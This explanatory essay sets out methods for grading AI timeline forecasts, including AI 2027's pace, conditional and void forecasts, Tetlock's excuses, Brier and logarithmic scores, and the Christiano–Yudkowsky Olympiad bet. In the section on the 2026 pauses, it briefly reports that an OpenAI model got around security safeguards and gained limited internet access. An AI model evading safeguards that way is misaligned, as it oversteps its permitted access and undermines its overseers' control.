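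Good made his 1959 forecast conditional on someone building the artificial brain within a hundred years, which he thought likely. If it arrives between now and 2059, he was wrong about the date. If nobody has built one by then, the condition will have failed, and his only mistake will have been thinking it likely. Some people would say that today's AI systems are already "really useful" artificial brains, in which case they came more than thirty years after the latest date he predicted.

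A grader should judge each of these forecasts as it stood when Good made it. His later dates don't cancel the earlier ones, though he was sensible to change his mind. The four forecasts shouldn't count as separate failures either, because they all rest on the same mistaken view of the problem. Nor should a grader choose whichever window fits best, since Good's 1959 and 1970 intervals together cover every year from 1972 to 2004.

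Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave two timeframes in one essay. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) opens by saying that people will have the means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years", that is, by 2023. Vinge later notes that AI enthusiasts have been making such claims for thirty years. To avoid "relative-time ambiguity", he adds that he'll be surprised if the event occurs before 2005 or after 2030.

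If someone creates a superhuman intelligence in 2028, Vinge's prediction will have missed by five years on the first window and been right on the second. He offered the second as the more precise version, so it should carry more weight, but the record should include both. As of late 2026, the first window has closed without superhuman intelligence, though people could argue about whether the "means" existed. The second is still open, and he was right that nothing of the kind would happen before 2005. "Surprised" is also a hedge, since a person who would be surprised by something may still give it a one-in-ten chance.

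### How fast is *AI 2027* coming true?

*AI 2027* gave 2027 as its authors' most likely year, not as a deadline, so counting the dates it has hit or missed would be a poor way to judge it. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, instead estimated how fast events were moving compared with the scenario. In February 2026, they put progress on the quantitative predictions for 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later added that by July newer data suggested "more like 75%".

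Some predictions did well. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, against a forecast of $18 billion. Others did badly. The scenario expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, which is 2.5 of the expected 13 points. (Forecasters in a separate survey about 2025 were also too optimistic about this test.)

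The pace can be turned into a new date. Pace is the forecast time divided by the actual time:

pace = (forecast date − start) / (new date − start)

Rearranging this gives:

new date = start + (forecast date − start) / pace

Kokotajlo and colleagues published the scenario on April 3, 2025. In a later calculation, they used the beginning of 2027, 21 months after publication, as the date for full automation of coding. At 65% of the forecast pace, 21 months become 21/0.65, or about 32, which moves the date to December 2027. The scenario has superintelligence at the end of 2027, 33 months after publication. At the same pace, that becomes 51 months, or mid-2029.

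The count should begin at the start of the scenario. In February 2026, 11 months remained until the beginning of 2027. Dividing only those months by 0.65 gives 17 months, or July 2027, which is five months too early because it ignores how far the world had already fallen behind the scenario.

The formula also assumes the pace stays the same. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly. When they allowed for this, the period from automated coding to superintelligence shifted from between late 2027 and mid-2029 to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

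### Averages and curves

The February grading also supports figures other than 65%. Using those figures in the formula gives the following results for full coding automation.

| Way of grading | Pace | Date |
|---|---|---|
| By category, lowest average | 0.58 | April 2028 |
| By category, highest average | 0.66 | November 2027 |
| By prediction, mean | 0.75 | August 2027 |
| By prediction, median | 0.84 | May 2027 |
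| METR's measurements only, against the curve first published | 0.66 | November 2027 |
| METR's measurements only, against the corrected curve | 1.04 | December 2026 |

The first four rows differ because they use different averaging methods. According to a footnote in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power. If all seven were exactly on pace and the other eight, two in each of four categories, were going at half the forecast pace, an average over predictions would be (7 × 1 + 8 × 0.5)/15, or 73%. An average over categories would be (1 + 4 × 0.5)/5, or 60%.

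The authors prefer to average by category because they learn less about the speed of AI progress from computing power than from other measures. They are most unsure how capable an AI a given amount of computing will produce, and they can track capabilities directly. Their argument is reasonable, and following it made their own grade worse. But averaging by category gives a category with one doubtful measurement as much weight as one with seven good ones.

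The last two rows use the same measurements from METR, a research organization that tests AI systems. METR estimates how long a coding task can be, in human working time, before an AI's success rate falls below 80%. Because of an error, the graph published in April 2025 showed this length growing faster than the underlying model implied. Progress has been slower than the graph's curve and slightly faster than a central curve from the model.

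Graders should normally be suspicious when forecasters say, after seeing the results, that they meant to publish a different number. This correction is more credible than most because the model was public in 2025, so other people could check what it implied. But readers at the time saw the graph, and the fair score for the graph is 0.66, while 1.04 is the score for the model.

A pace can also be misleading when the starting estimate is later revised. One of the scenario's measures was how much AI speeds up AI research, and in February its pace was only 17%. A writer at Second Thoughts took this to mean that the speedup was 17% of the predicted speedup. Kokotajlo replied in the comments that the speedup had grown about as fast as expected, but from a lower starting point, because the authors had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025.

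In a made-up example, a forecaster believes that AI speeds up research by 20% today and will speed it up by 50% in a year. A year later the speedup is 25%, and better evidence shows that it was only 5% at the start. Measured from the original estimate of 20%, the speedup rose 5 of the predicted 30 points, or 17% of the predicted pace. Measured from the corrected 5%, it rose 20 points, or 67% of the predicted pace. The 17% figure is better for judging the original forecast, and the 67% figure is better for guessing what will happen next.

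### Who graded it

Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work. They published a spreadsheet of every prediction and result, and some of their choices made their predictions look less accurate, but they also chose which measures to include. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the range to roughly 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. By then they had dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the poor result on SWE-bench, and the computing predictions for late 2025, most of which had been on pace. They had a reason to drop old predictions, but February's 65% and August's range are based on different sets of predictions.

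According to the AI Futures Project, the biggest error in August was about public awareness of AI, which the scenario had measured with a survey. The authors wondered whether they should have chosen a better measure, since AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year earlier. In the comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, a reader objected that the authors mostly encounter people who are interested in AI, and that the survey was more trustworthy than their impression. One of the authors agreed that others should trust the survey more. He also passed on a different objection, that public awareness doesn't affect how fast AI improves and so doesn't belong in an estimate of dates. A grader can accept both points by recording the miss but leaving it out of the estimate of pace.

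Outside checks vary even more. In the autumn of 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* put the world "roughly one month behind" the scenario. At about the same time, Ryan Greenblatt thought it was four months behind. Six months had passed since publication, so the first estimate implies a pace of about 5/6 and the second about 2/6. Under the formula, full coding automation would arrive in spring 2027 at the first pace and in mid-2030 at the second. An early disagreement of three months can therefore grow to three years, which is a good reason not to extrapolate from the first few months of a forecast.

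In October 2026, Todd called *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts he had looked at. The scenario predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. But for the overall pace, Todd cites the authors' own estimate that progress was 70–90% as fast as predicted, so he doesn't give an independent estimate.

The harshest outside review is Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using data from OpenAI and Google, he estimates that the longest real tasks on which AI succeeds 80% of the time are about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. By his account, the scenario's task lengths are more than 100 times too long. Naam acknowledges that the scenario used METR's test tasks and said that real work might be quite different, so his evidence counts mainly against treating those tests as a measure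 of real work. The size of the miss also depends on the units used. A hundredfold error in task length is about seven doublings, or a delay of a little over two years if task lengths doubled every four months. The delay would be longer if, as Naam thinks, task lengths are growing much more slowly than that in real work.

### Forecasts that are still open

In late 2026, the right verdict on the central claim of *AI 2027* is "open". Its authors wrote in February that, even by the end of 2026, it would probably be hard to be highly confident about whether an AI takeoff would begin in 2027. A grader can still say which way the evidence points. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, which grades another well-known forecast of AGI by 2027, does this by sorting predictions into wrong, on track, open and too early to grade. It also states in advance what evidence would change each verdict,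 so readers can check later whether the grades followed the evidence.

How much the evidence should change someone's confidence depends on what else they know. In August, Kokotajlo noted that a 75% pace pointed to automated coding in mid-2027 and a 60% pace to early 2028. Three other methods had already given him similar dates, so he moved his forecast forward by only one month.

Three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that if this was right, the speedup from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expected an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them,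 had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

This was a large change in their forecast, but it didn't make the scenario correct. The five months apply to one measure, and METR said it wouldn't be surprised by a rate anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), outsiders can't check the estimate properly because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Other parts of the scenario were behind. In August the authors had found no sign that China had merged its AI projects, which happens in mid-2026 in the story. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed that dates should move earlier but still put the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

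On November 20, METR staff reported that the AI abilities most relevant to AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). If tests can no longer distinguish one system from the next, a grader may be unable to measure the pace and have to wait for the predicted events themselves. At the end of 2027, it should be possible to say whether the takeoff came in the authors' most likely year. If it didn't, judging their original median dates will take longer.

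## How should a prediction with conditions be judged?

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Twenty days later, Anthropic announced that it had put off training its next model. If 2027 ends without such an AI, critics will call the forecast wrong, and defenders may reply that it no longer applied. A grader has to know how to judge a forecast whose condition failed, and whether this condition failed.

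### When the condition fails

Consider the forecast "If funding holds, AI will translate as well as professionals by 2030." It has four possible outcomes.

| | Machines match professionals by 2030 | Machines fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Funding holds | Right | Wrong |
| Funding collapses | Void | Void |

A void forecast is judged neither right nor wrong, just as a bookmaker returns the stakes when rain cancels a match. The forecaster predicted how translation would develop if funding stayed steady, and because it didn't, we never saw whether the prediction would have come true.

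In standard logic, however, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so it counts as true whenever A is false. By that rule, the translation forecast would be correct if funding collapsed. Anyone could build a perfect record by choosing false conditions, because "If the Moon is made of cheese, AGI will arrive in 2027" would be correct, and so would "If the Moon is made of cheese, AGI will not arrive in 2027."

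The two meanings also give different probabilities. Suppose a forecaster thinks funding has a 10% chance of holding and that, if it does, machines have a 20% chance of matching professionals. The conditional forecast has a probability of 20%. The logician's sentence is false only if funding holds and the machines fall short, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.8, or 8%. It is therefore 92% likely to be true, although the forecaster expects the machines to fall short even if funding holds.

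We can still learn from a void forecast. If funding collapses in 2027 and machines match professionals in 2029 anyway, they would almost certainly have done so with more money. It is still fairer to void the forecast whether or not the predicted event happens, and to add a note about what happened. If a grader counted successes after a failed condition as hits but voided failures, the forecaster could not lose once the condition failed.

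Small changes in a condition's wording can change the grade. "Machines will match professionals only if funding holds" predicts that they won't if funding collapses, so the forecast would be wrong if funding collapsed and machines still matched professionals in 2029. Conditions also need to be as precise as the predicted events. The grader has to decide how big a cut in funding counts as a collapse, and a collapse in 2031 can't void a forecast for 2030.

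### Where conditions come from

Every forecast rests on background assumptions as well as any stated conditions. Forecasters rarely state these assumptions as plainly as Grace and colleagues did in their survey, which assumed that science would continue undisturbed. A grader can reasonably accept an unwritten assumption if almost everyone at the time, including people who disagreed with the forecast, would have taken it for granted. For example, a grader could accept the assumption that no nuclear war would destroy the world's chip factories, but not that there would be no recession or shortage of training data, because anyone forecasting AI should have allowed for those.

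Some conditions are under the forecaster's control. In March 2025 Anthropic said it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, and it said nothing about how fast companies would choose to go. In September 2026 its chief executive called on the industry to slow down so that safety work could keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). If powerful AI arrives late, Anthropic could say that it and others chose to wait. That might be true, but a forecaster who can make a condition fail can use it to avoid being judged wrong. If the deadline passes without powerful AI, the prediction should therefore be judged a miss, with a note that the company held back. The note matters because nobody should want a laboratory to hurry in order to be proved right.

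Finally, conditions that the forecaster adds after the deadline may offer a good explanation of what went wrong, but they can't change the original prediction.

### The panel that said 2050

A condition can also get lost when a forecast has two parts. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes how the institute surveyed its standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) that April and May. The institute asked how likely it was that more than half of the panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. It then asked when this would happen if it did happen.

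The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that costs at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system had to be able to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100. Assuming agreement came by then, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065.

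The Forecasting Research Institute's heading for these results gives 2050 as the median date but leaves out the condition. This makes 2050 sound like the date by which the experts thought AGI had an even chance of arriving. But without the condition, a single forecaster who held all these views would give AGI a lower chance of arriving by each date.

| Date | Chance, if agreement comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
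|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 0.8 × 25% = 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 0.8 × 50% = 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 0.8 × 75% = 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

This forecaster's unconditional median is the date when the overall chance reaches 50%. The conditional chance is then 50/80, or 62.5%, halfway between the values for 2050 and 2065. If the chance rises steadily between those years, the median is about 2057. A forecaster who gave agreement less than a 50% chance before 2100 would have no unconditional median this century, however early the conditional one was.

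The 2050 date won't have failed if the panelists still don't agree in 2051. It becomes void only if the century ends without agreement. Grading early can mislead, because in 2045 the only forecasts of this kind with a known arrival date will be those whose event has already happened. A grader who looks only at those will conclude that conditional dates like 2050 are too late.

### Why we can't multiply the group's medians

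The 40% is an imaginary forecaster's estimate. The panel's median probability of 80% and its median year of 2050 may come from different people, so multiplying 80% by the 50% chance implied by the median year needn't give the panel's median chance of AGI by 2050. Here are two invented panels of three people.

| | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
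| **Panel 1** | | | |
| Ana | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Ben | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| Carl | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 45% |
| **Panel 2** | | | |
| Dina | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Ed | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Fay | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 25% |

Both panels have medians of 80% and 50%, whose product is 40%, but the median overall chance is 45% in the first panel and 25% in the second. To find the median overall chance, we have to multiply each person's two answers and then take the median of the results.

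Atkinson also started with each person's answers in another AGI forecast. He fitted a curve to them showing the chance that AGI would arrive by any given date, then combined everyone's curves. The combined chance passed 50% in 2043.

A survey can avoid the problem by asking for unconditional probabilities. In a 2022 tournament, described in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, forecasters gave the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm, by each of several dates, that AGI existed. The median superforecaster gave 1% for 2030 and 20.5% for 2050. A grader can use these figures without any multiplication, but shouldn't compare them with the 40% to infer a change in opinion, because the event and the forecasters were different.

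### "As fast as is technically feasible"

The AI Futures Project's forecasts now have a condition that earlier ones lacked. In January 2026, it described its authors' own dates as forecasts of "what will happen in the world". In the August update, it admitted that it had not been clear about whether those dates allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention. Its supplementary materials had implied that they did, but the authors hadn't thought much about it, and some had assumed there would be no slowdowns. From then on, all the forecasts would be conditional on progress going "as fast as is technically feasible".

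The new condition shouldn't apply to the old forecasts. Readers in January had good reason to think the dates were about the real world, and a grader should judge them that way. The group also edited its supplementary materials to match the new policy, so anyone checking an older forecast needs an archived copy. But the group announced the change long before most of its dates were due, so it doesn't look like an attempt to escape a bad result.

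The condition is also too strict to take literally. AI companies never go as fast as they technically could, because they spend time and computing power on customers, safety tests and paperwork. If any avoidable delay voided the forecasts, nobody could show them to be wrong. The November wording, "no substantial deliberate slowdown", is more practical, although it leaves open how much slowdown counts as substantial.

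### How long a pause is long enough?

By the end of 2026, two of the leading companies had interrupted their work. OpenAI paused training its most capable models in September, after one of them got around security safeguards and gained limited internet access. It resumed training on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced this only on October 23, so outsiders could have kept counting days of the pause for three weeks after it ended.

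Anthropic's delay was longer. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that the company put off pretraining its next model until at least January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using it in research to make future models more capable.

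*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay of at least six weeks "very substantial", which is almost the wording of the condition. But he was comparing six weeks with the gap between American AI companies, which are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about a tenth of the time from the November forecast to the end of 2027.

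An interruption can excuse a miss only if it lasted at least as long as the miss. Suppose the predicted AI researcher arrives on March 1, 2028, two months after the deadline of December 31, 2027. If Anthropic's delay held everything up by exactly six weeks, the AI would have arrived on January 19 without it, which is still too late. The six weeks could excuse only an arrival by February 11. If Anthropic also trained four frontier models in 2027 and waited 14 days after each, those waits would add 56 days and move the limit to April 7.

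These are generous limits, since a six-week pause usually delays the final result by less than six weeks. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued and would make up for part of the delay. A competitor could also build such an AI first, so if OpenAI was only two weeks behind Anthropic, a delay at Anthropic alone would hold up the first such AI by at most two weeks.

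Part of the delay was also publicly known before the forecast. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that Anthropic had mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in a stock-market filing on October 26. Lifland and colleagues published on November 10, so they could have allowed for it. An interruption can excuse a forecast only to the extent that the forecaster couldn't have known about it.

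Tech Trenches also objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see the new one. This makes the length of the delay hard to check. Tech Trenches does accept that some work probably moved, because a false statement in a prospectus could get the company into legal trouble.

So the pauses of 2026 would excuse the forecast for missing by a few weeks, but not by a year. A larger slowdown is possible. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier laboratory wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next. Over three generations of models, that could add six to nine months, which most people would call substantial. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

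Lifland (2026), one of the forecasters, described Anthropic's steps as "not far enough" in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* and said that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. He was writing about safety, so his comment doesn't settle what "substantial" means in the forecast. It would still be odd for the group to say in 2028 that these steps were enough to void the forecast. The simplest remedy would be for the group to publish a minimum for "substantial" now, such as three months' delay at all the leading companies.

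A reader who wants to know what will happen also needs the chance of a slowdown. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI researcher has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and that the chance of a slowdown is 30%. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%. The AI Futures Project thinks the conditional figure is more informative. It is better for testing the group's technical judgment, but in this example a reader who relied on it alone would expect the AI researcher to arrive in 2027, even though the overall chance is below 50%.

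### Tetlock's catalogue of excuses

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), his book about the long study of political experts, Philip Tetlock described seven main defenses that forecasters used after being wrong. The middle column applies them to the translation forecast, assuming that funding held and the machines fell short.

| Defense | What the forecaster might say | How a grader can answer |
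|---|---|---|
| The conditions weren't met | "I assumed that companies would buy better training data" | Did you say so? |
| An outside shock | "Nobody foresaw the earthquake that shut the chip factories" | Would it have happened without the earthquake? |
| It nearly happened | "The machine lost by two articles out of 200" | That makes it a narrow miss |
| The timing was off | "Wait until 2033" | The date was part of the forecast |
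| Such things are unpredictable | "Technology is chaotic" | Then you shouldn't have been so confident |
| It was the right mistake | "Better to warn translators too early than too late" | That defends the warning, not the forecast |
| An unlikely outcome occurred | "I said 80%, and this was the other 20%" | Possibly, but we need your other forecasts to tell |

Each of these can be honest. A forecaster who gives many events an 80% chance should be wrong about a fifth of them. Earthquakes do sometimes shut factories. Some experts who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to stay in power said after its fall that the hardliners' coup of August 1991 had almost succeeded, and they may have been right.

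Tetlock was suspicious of the defenses because experts used them so unevenly. Those who had been wrong found them much more persuasive than those who had been right, and hardly anyone whose forecast came true volunteered that it had nearly failed. A grader can correct for this by asking whether the same argument would also have lowered the score of a forecast that came true. If a forecast about machine translation gets some credit for nearly coming true, one that came true because the machine won by two articles should get slightly less than full credit.

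A forecast is void if the forecaster stated a condition beforehand, the condition failed, and the outcome would have been different if it had held. For a background assumption that everyone shared, the grader can waive the first requirement but not the other two. Simon and Newell's condition about the rules of chess, for instance, can't excuse their forecast, because the outcome would have been the same whether or not the condition held.

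Here are the answers for some excuses that people may offer in 2027 and 2028.

| Possible excuse | Stated beforehand? | Did the condition fail? | Would it have changed the outcome? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 forecast missed because the company delayed training | No | There was none | Only for a miss of a few weeks | A miss, with a note |
| The AI Futures Project's 2027 forecast missed by a year because of the pauses of 2026 | Yes | Doubtful | No | A miss |
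| The same forecast missed by a year because governments stopped frontier training for 18 months | Yes | Yes | Probably | Void |

The third question is the hardest because nobody observed what would have happened without the interruption. Graders can look at how fast measured progress was before the interruption. If it was already far too slow to reach the forecast event by 2027, an 18-month stop beginning in the middle of the year wouldn't excuse the error.

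### Predictions that change the outcome

Anthropic's and the AI Futures Project's forecasts are also harder to judge because they may change how people act. The sociologist Robert Merton discussed this effect in a 1936 essay. One of his examples was Karl Marx's prediction that wealth would become concentrated while workers grew poorer. Merton argued that the prediction encouraged workers to organize, and that their unions then slowed or prevented some of what Marx had predicted.

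In 1948 Merton gave the opposite effect its usual name, the self-fulfilling prophecy. He imagined a sound bank that fails because its depositors hear a rumor that it is about to fail and rush to withdraw their money. His original definition was narrow, requiring the belief to be false at first and to become true only because people acted on it. He warned that the prophet would then point to what happened as proof of having been right all along.

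A sceptical prediction about machine translation may have helped to make itself come true. In 1966, an American advisory committee reported that useful machine translation was not in immediate prospect, and the US government then cut funding for the field sharply. We therefore can't tell how good the committee's judgment was from the slow progress of the next decade, because its own report had led to the cuts. Optimistic forecasts can also affect progress, by attracting investors and researchers.

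A self-fulfilling forecast counts as true, because the event happened. But the forecaster deserves less credit for skill, since the outcome is weaker evidence that they understood what would have happened without the forecast. A self-defeating forecast made without conditions counts as false. A forecaster who wants to warn people can avoid this by saying what will happen "unless we act", which makes the forecast void if people do act.

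Kokotajlo and colleagues wanted *AI 2027* to be accurate, but also hoped it would start a conversation about "how to steer toward positive futures". In its November forecast, the same group stated a condition and, a paragraph later, called for an industry-wide pause. If the pause happens, the forecast will be void, so the group won't be able to say that events proved it right, and critics won't be able to argue that the pause was unnecessary because the AI never came.

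To say that a warning worked, we need evidence that people acted because of it. OpenAI's September pause doesn't qualify, because the company was responding to what its own model had done. Anthropic's delay is a better candidate. By Lotz's account, Amodei said that no incident had prompted it, and researchers and industry leaders had been calling for slower development for months. But Amodei also had his own reasons to worry, including progress that he described as much faster since about the summer, so it is hard to say how much anyone else's forecast contributed.

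A grader also needs evidence that the action made a difference, and the best evidence comes from places that ignored the warning. Before the year 2000, engineers warned that many computers would mishandle the new date, and governments and companies spent heavily on repairs. Very little went wrong, but countries that had prepared much less, such as Italy, also had few serious problems, which makes it less clear that the repairs prevented a disaster. The comparison is imperfect because those countries used a good deal of software that companies elsewhere had already fixed. An international pause in AI would be even harder to assess if every country took part, because there would be no country without a pause to compare with.

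## How is a forecast given as a probability scored?

A 20% forecast isn't refuted just because the event happens, so "I said 80%, and this was the other 20%" is sometimes a fair defense. Several such events might show that the forecasts were wrong. If someone gives ten unrelated events a 20% chance each and five of them happen, the forecasts were probably too low, because at those odds five or more would happen only about 3% of the time.

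One outcome can still favor one forecaster over another. Suppose Gita gives an event a 20% chance, Hugo gives it 60%, and it happens. Hugo gave it three times the probability Gita did, so the outcome favors him with a likelihood ratio of three to one. A reader who trusted them equally beforehand can now put the odds at three to one that Hugo had the better understanding. He may still have understood the subject badly, since a third person might have said 95%. If the event hadn't happened, the outcome would have favored Gita by 80% to 40%, or two to one.

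### Brier and logarithmic scores

To judge many forecasts together, graders score each one and average the scores. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Gita's 20% forecast scores (0.2 − 1)², or 0.64, if the event happens and 0.04 if it doesn't.

The logarithmic score depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Measured in bits, the penalty is −log₂ of that probability, which is the number of times we have to halve 100% to reach it. A forecaster who gave 50% to what happened gets a penalty of 1 bit, and one who gave it 25% gets 2. Lower is better for both scores as defined here, although some forecasting sites reverse the sign of the logarithmic score.

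| Stated probability | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't | Log penalty if it happens | Log penalty if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 2.3 bits | 0.3 bits |
| 1% | 0.980 | 0.0001 | 6.6 bits | 0.01 bits |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 0.000001 | 10.0 bits | 0.001 bits |

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most for forecasts that were nearly certain. When an unlikely event happens, forecasts of 1% and 0.1% get almost the same Brier score, but the logarithmic penalty is more than three bits larger for the 0.1% forecast. That makes the logarithmic score better for forecasts of rare disasters, but a single 0% forecast for an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty, which makes the forecaster's average penalty infinite too, however good the other forecasts were.

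Both scores reward people for reporting the probability they believe. If Gita thinks an event has a 20% chance of happening and reports the probability p, she expects a Brier score of 0.2(1 − p)² + 0.8p². This is lowest, at 0.16, when p is 20%. If she reported 0% to sound decisive, she would expect 0.20. If the score didn't square the error, she would expect a penalty of 0.32 for reporting 20% and only 0.20 for reporting 0%, so she would do best to round every forecast to 0% or 100%.

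### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

In November 2021 the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued online about whether AI would advance smoothly or in sudden jumps. They wanted a disagreement they could settle within a few years, and they found one about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which school students attempt six very hard problems. The usual summary is that Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of winning gold by the end of 2025 and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%.

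Christiano (2022) confirms both numbers in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He started below 4% and moved to 8% after looking at past problems and medal thresholds. Yudkowsky first said "at least 16%", then more than 16%. After emailing Yudkowsky, Christiano treated the forecast as exactly 16%, which matters because "at least 16%" has no definite score. They were betting credibility, and Christiano wrote that Yudkowsky would earn one bit of credit if AI won gold, while he would earn an eighth of a bit if it didn't.

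The terms of the bet are less settled than the numbers. Christiano's forecast was about an AI that was built before the contest and won gold under its time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had written of "the technical capability existing by end of 2025", which could include an AI built after that year's contest in July. On the page of a prediction market about the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano said he would probably have given 10% to a version in which AIs could attempt the 2025 problems until December. He also added details such as no partial credit and no changes to the system once anyone had seen the problems. Yudkowsky hadn't offered a definition, so these are Christiano's terms.

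The difference turned out not to matter. In July 2025 a Google DeepMind system solved five of the six problems within the time limit and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold, according to Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. OpenAI announced the same score. The contest's own coordinators graded DeepMind's answers, but they didn't examine the system, so we have only the company's word that it followed the rules. Christiano accepted that the event had happened. (DeepMind had reached the silver standard in 2024, but its systems needed two to three days, and Christiano had said in advance that a silver would earn Yudkowsky nothing.)

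| | Christiano, 8% | Yudkowsky, 16% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.846 | 0.706 |
| Log penalty | 3.64 bits | 2.64 bits |
| Brier score if no AI had won gold | 0.006 | 0.026 |
| Log penalty if no AI had won gold | 0.12 bits | 0.25 bits |

The likelihood ratio is 0.16/0.08, or 2, in Yudkowsky's favor. That is the one bit Christiano had promised, because a bit is a factor of two. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favor, because both men expected that outcome.

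Yudkowsky therefore scored better, even though he forecast that the event probably wouldn't happen. Someone who had said 50% would have scored 0.25 and beaten them both. The prediction market would also have beaten them, with a Brier score of 0.36, if we score it at 40%, where one trader left it shortly after it opened. But the market was new, and the same trader had just pushed it down from 58%, so its price is weak evidence of what people in general believed.

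### How much the Olympiad shows

Christiano at first suggested that someone who had weighted the two men equally should give Yudkowsky twice the weight if AI won gold. He soon moved this to a footnote and said that not changing one's mind much would be reasonable. One commenter had proposed a factor of about 1.05. The likelihood ratio of 2 compares the two men's probabilities, which may represent their general views poorly. Neither had thought about the Olympiad for long, and Christiano called the bet a test of "a particular intuition" about a field he had never worked in.

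The choice of topic also favored Yudkowsky. Christiano later pointed out that Yudkowsky had picked the thing he most disagreed with. They had also looked for events that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that he too could lose badly, but they found no clear disagreement that would be settled in time.

Luck in the choice of problems also affected the result. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems the AIs solved were no harder than ones that AI could already solve. By one American coach's ratings, only one other Olympiad since 2000 had so many easy or medium problems. With two hard problems, as in a normal year, the same systems might have missed gold. In that case Christiano would have come out slightly ahead, even though his understanding of AI was the same.

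The sixth problem was exceptionally hard, and no AI solved it. Christiano had separately given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of the contests, and by his definition the hardest problem in 2025 was the sixth. That forecast scores 0.0016. Yudkowsky gave no number for it, so we can't use it to compare the two of them, but Christiano's doubts about the hardest problems held up better than his doubts about gold.

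Like Greenblatt, Christiano had written down in advance what he would conclude if he lost. For example, he wrote that a gold medal might raise the probability he gave to transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%.

### Grading the 2016 survey

With a larger set of forecasts, a grader can check calibration as well as average scores. In 2016, AI Impacts asked AI researchers about 32 milestones, such as folding laundry, writing simple Python code and winning at the video game Angry Birds. For each milestone, the researchers gave the number of years until it had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible.

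Levermore (2023) compared the median answers with what AI had publicly achieved by February 2023. He scored the forecasts at five and a half years because the survey counted a task as feasible if a leading laboratory could accomplish it within a year. He also rounded the probabilities down, so a milestone that the researchers gave 10% after three years and 50% after ten counted as 10%. The results below come from his published table of forecasts and verdicts.

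| Probability after rounding | Milestones | Happened | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or less | 24 | 6 | 25% |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 43% |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 100% |

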